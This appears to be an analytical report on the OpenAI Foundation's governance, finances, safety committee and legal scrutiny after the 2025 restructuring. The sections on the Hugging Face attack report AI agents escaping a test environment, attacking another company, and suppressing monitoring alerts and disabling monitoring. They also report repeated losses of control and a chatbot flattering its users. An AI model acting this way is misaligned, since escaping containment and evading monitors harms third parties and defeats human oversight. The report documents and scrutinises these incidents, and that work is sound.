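The tax filing that The New York Times described in December 2026 gave the first public indication of the warrant's value. It listed $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These rights are probably the warrant. If so, it would add about 19% to the value of the Foundation's shares, which may not make up for the caps. In the $5 trillion example above, the warrant would have to give the Foundation another 54% of the company to match the old terms.

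OpenAI says the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". This claim depends on the warrant, or on Microsoft selling shares, because Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's at closing.

### What the Foundation has given so far

On the day of the restructuring, OpenAI announced, without a timetable, that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against AI's risks. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, less than 0.2% of the pledge. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of the Times report. The approved grants equal 4% of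 the pledge, but some may not count toward it, since the Foundation has added jobs and community support to its program.

The Foundation is also spending slowly for a charity of its size. US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which has recently approved spending at a rate of about $1.5 billion a year. Not For Private Gain found this surprising because Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money spent now could matter far more than money spent in ten years.

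The Foundation has a reasonable excuse for its slow start. It hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, and nearly all of its wealth is on paper. Under the old terms, it might have had to wait many years for any large sum, because investors had to reach their caps first. Not For Private Gain itself counts the chance to spend sooner as a benefit of the restructuring and praises the Foundation's choice of causes and some of its early hires.

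Critics also worry that the grants will serve the company. Mowshowitz expected the Foundation to spend much of its money buying OpenAI's services for other nonprofits. Not For Private Gain pointed to June 2026, when the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their part from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid too, the Foundation was covering a corporate expense.

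Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial bears on the arguments about both money and control. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, and the Foundation does not need its own laboratory to supervise the company. But Not For Private Gain expressed concern that Taylor, who chairs both boards, had described the Foundation without mentioning its duty to oversee the company's safety decisions.

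## How the Foundation's powers have been used since the deal

By December 2026 the Foundation had held its new powers for just over a year. In that time three directors joined its board. OpenAI released the first model it rated as critical for cybersecurity, its AI agents attacked another company, and it filed for a stock market listing. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee has testified that the committee delayed some releases. California has sued both the Foundation and the company, but under laws that apply to any business.

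### Nine of eleven directors sit on both boards

In July 2026 David Vélez, who founded and runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, joined only the Foundation's board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, now also sit on the company's board, a slightly smaller share than the seven of eight at the closing.

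*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published on its first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The critics suspected that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move because it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The timing is weak evidence, since the memorandum already required OpenAI to have a second Foundation-only director by late October, seven weeks after the appointment.

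The critics may have been too lenient. Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, recruiting a newcomer was not enough, and one of the seven directors who sat on both boards should have left the company's. If it means in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The first reading fits the sentence better, but under either one, two directors would serve only on the Foundation's board.

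Christiano and Kolter have two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If the board decides by simple majority, they need the support of four directors who also sit on the company's board before the Foundation can replace a company director or sue the company. On their own, they can still ask awkward questions and warn the attorneys general.

### Directors' stakes in OpenAI's business partners

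Evidence from the Musk trial added detail about directors' outside interests. According to the report card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. OpenAI has also been negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman holds a stake worth about $1.7 billion. Altman's holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion.

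These interests create a different problem from the conflict between mission and profit. A director who owns part of a supplier gains if OpenAI overpays it, while the Foundation and OpenAI's other shareholders lose.

The report card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", which is a stronger claim than the evidence it lists supports. Delaware law allows a corporation to do business with a firm that one of its directors partly owns if disinterested directors approve the deal knowing of the interest, or if the terms are fair. To judge the Cerebras contract, an outsider would need to know who voted on it and what competing suppliers offered. The memorandum requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict of interest policies (paragraph 16) but leaves their content to OpenAI.

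### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial that it had exercised its authority to delay model releases. Not For Private Gain called this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to carry out its oversight role, which seems fair. Kolter was under oath and describing his own committee's decisions, but the committee has had its powers since September 2024, so some of the delays may predate the restructuring. A delay also shows independence only if management wanted to go ahead with the release.

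More is known about the release of GPT-6 Astra, though not about the committee's part in it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating. OpenAI judged that a suitably equipped Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction.

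OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful use of these abilities, and the company gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the most powerful abilities.

The company's own framework already required stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level, so the slowdown did not depend on the committee's distinctive power, which is to stop a release that the framework would allow. Because the committee has an approval right, the release suggests that it accepted the new safeguards, or at least did not reject them.

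The report card also says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" the committee, but the memorandum has no such clause. The closest is paragraph 13, which entitles the Foundation to the company's staff and resources and gives the Foundation's board the last word. So if the committee is short of experts, the first thing to establish is whether the Foundation has asked for them. Not having asked would arguably be a more serious failing than the one the report card alleges, because the Foundation could fix it itself.

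The report card is also partly wrong about OpenAI's safety groups. According to its summary, OpenAI has dissolved four of them since the restructuring, but its own details spread the closures over roughly two years. OpenAI disbanded two, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. The other two were Mission Alignment and Preparedness, and OpenAI dissolved Preparedness shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have moved the team's work elsewhere, but the committee oversees safety processes across the company, so it had the authority to question the decision.

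### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, hundreds of agents acted together over roughly two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also states that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

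The committee's power to halt a release did not apply here, because the agents were running on models still in testing. But its remit also covers safety practices during development, including how OpenAI tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. Researchers can have good reasons for this, such as learning what a model can do without them, but it means the public's protection depends heavily on the test environment and on people watching it. The committee could have asked before July whether both were good enough. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not say whether it did.

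Once the agents had escaped, the committee could not have responded to something management had not noticed. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but the directors rely on management, which relies on its monitoring systems.

That monitoring has had further problems. According to the lawsuit, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The lawsuit also describes research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Better rules for the committee would not solve this problem, because the committee needs reliable information before it can use any of its powers.

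OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The report card objects that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary. The company, rather than the Foundation, also made these reforms. The most visible change at the Foundation in the weeks after the attack was Christiano's appointment, which filled a seat the memorandum already required.

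### Whether OpenAI removed safety from its mission

According to the report card, OpenAI "quietly dropped" explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. Elsewhere it describes the change more narrowly, as one to OpenAI's "mission-statement language". The difference matters because a charity describes its mission in several places, including its website and annual tax return, but its directors must legally serve the purpose defined in its certificate of incorporation.

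Under paragraph 3 of the memorandum, the Foundation would keep the mission in its certificate at the recapitalization, and the company would have an identical mission. Unless OpenAI broke that promise, rewording a mission statement elsewhere did not change the directors' duties. The mission-only rule for the company's directors also protects safety better than a word in a mission statement would. The critics can still argue that the new wording reflects OpenAI's priorities.

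The promise fixes the Foundation's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", so the Foundation's board might change it later by amending the Foundation's certificate. The memorandum's 21-day notice requirement covers changes to the company's mission, not the Foundation's. However, if the two missions must stay identical, the company would have to change its mission too, and the Foundation would then have to notify the attorney general.

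### What the attorneys general have done

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, quoted him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

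Delaware has gone less far. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served its own investigative subpoena. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over information, but it is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law or the 2025 conditions.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

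The complaint's caption cites only unfair competition and nuisance law, and its opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum or the Foundation's charitable duties. But the unfair competition law allows claims based on violations of other laws, so the case could still include claims based on charity law.

Bonta probably had practical reasons for this choice. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, California would have to show what the directors considered in making a decision, while a nuisance claim depends more on the danger itself. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach. Signing it did not prevent Bonta from suing on other grounds, because paragraph 23 leaves other litigation unaffected and paragraph 28 reserves all of the attorney general's rights.

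Some of the allegations could also amount to breaches of the memorandum. The complaint accuses OpenAI of "time and again prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety", and if the company's directors did that knowingly, they broke the mission-only rule. In paragraph 12, OpenAI commits to keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" from developing and deploying AI, but the wording is so loose that almost any effort might satisfy it.

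The closest match is paragraph 18, which requires OpenAI to work with the attorney general's office before their regular meetings to provide "timely information about its operations". The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the complaint is right, the access California negotiated in 2025 worked badly the first time the state urgently needed it.

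Bonta has put himself in an odd position by suing the Foundation as well as the company, because he is now seeking money from a charity whose assets he is responsible for protecting. Even if only the company were penalized, the Foundation would bear roughly 22 cents of every dollar through its shares. But the Foundation's committee has authority over safety practices, which is a good reason to want a court order that binds both.

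Critics had wanted Bonta to reopen the restructuring itself. In May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum were enough to guard against conflicts and provide independent oversight. Bonta cannot end the memorandum alone, but his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. The trial evidence about directors' investments would therefore help the coalition most if OpenAI had concealed them in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the attorneys general acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and board independence when they cleared the deal, so they knew about at least part of the problem.

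Other authorities have also relied mainly on consumer protection. On 12 June New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers advertising, personal data, the treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users before California filed its case, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Little of this legal pressure so far concerns whether the Foundation is doing its job.

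### How the planned listing raises the stakes

The 42-state subpoena arrived about a week after OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Condon (2026) also noted the timing in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. At that valuation, the Foundation's estimated 21% to 23% stake would be worth $210 billion to $230 billion before any new shares are issued. A 1% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation more than $2 billion, about twice the grants it had approved by December 2026. The company's directors may not weigh such losses in safety decisions, but once the shares trade publicly, everyone will be able to see how much value investors think a delayed release costs the company.

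A listing should also make OpenAI more transparent. OpenAI can file a draft confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, but must publish the document before it sells shares. US rules require companies to disclose significant transactions in which their directors have an interest, and to file their most important contracts. The public would probably learn more about OpenAI's dealings with Cerebras, Helion and Sierra. It might also see the terms of the warrant and the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. According to the report card, ten state attorneys general have already asked the commission to scrutinize Altman's business dealings before the listing, and the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation.

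The memorandum does not clearly give California the right to review the listing before it happens. A listing that did not change control, the mission, the Class N rights or the headquarters would probably not trigger the 21-day notice. After a listing, a court asked to alter the restructuring would have to consider the many new shareholders who had bought shares on the existing terms. The coalition therefore wanted Bonta to act before the listing. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, argued that until he does, the agreement will remain "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors".
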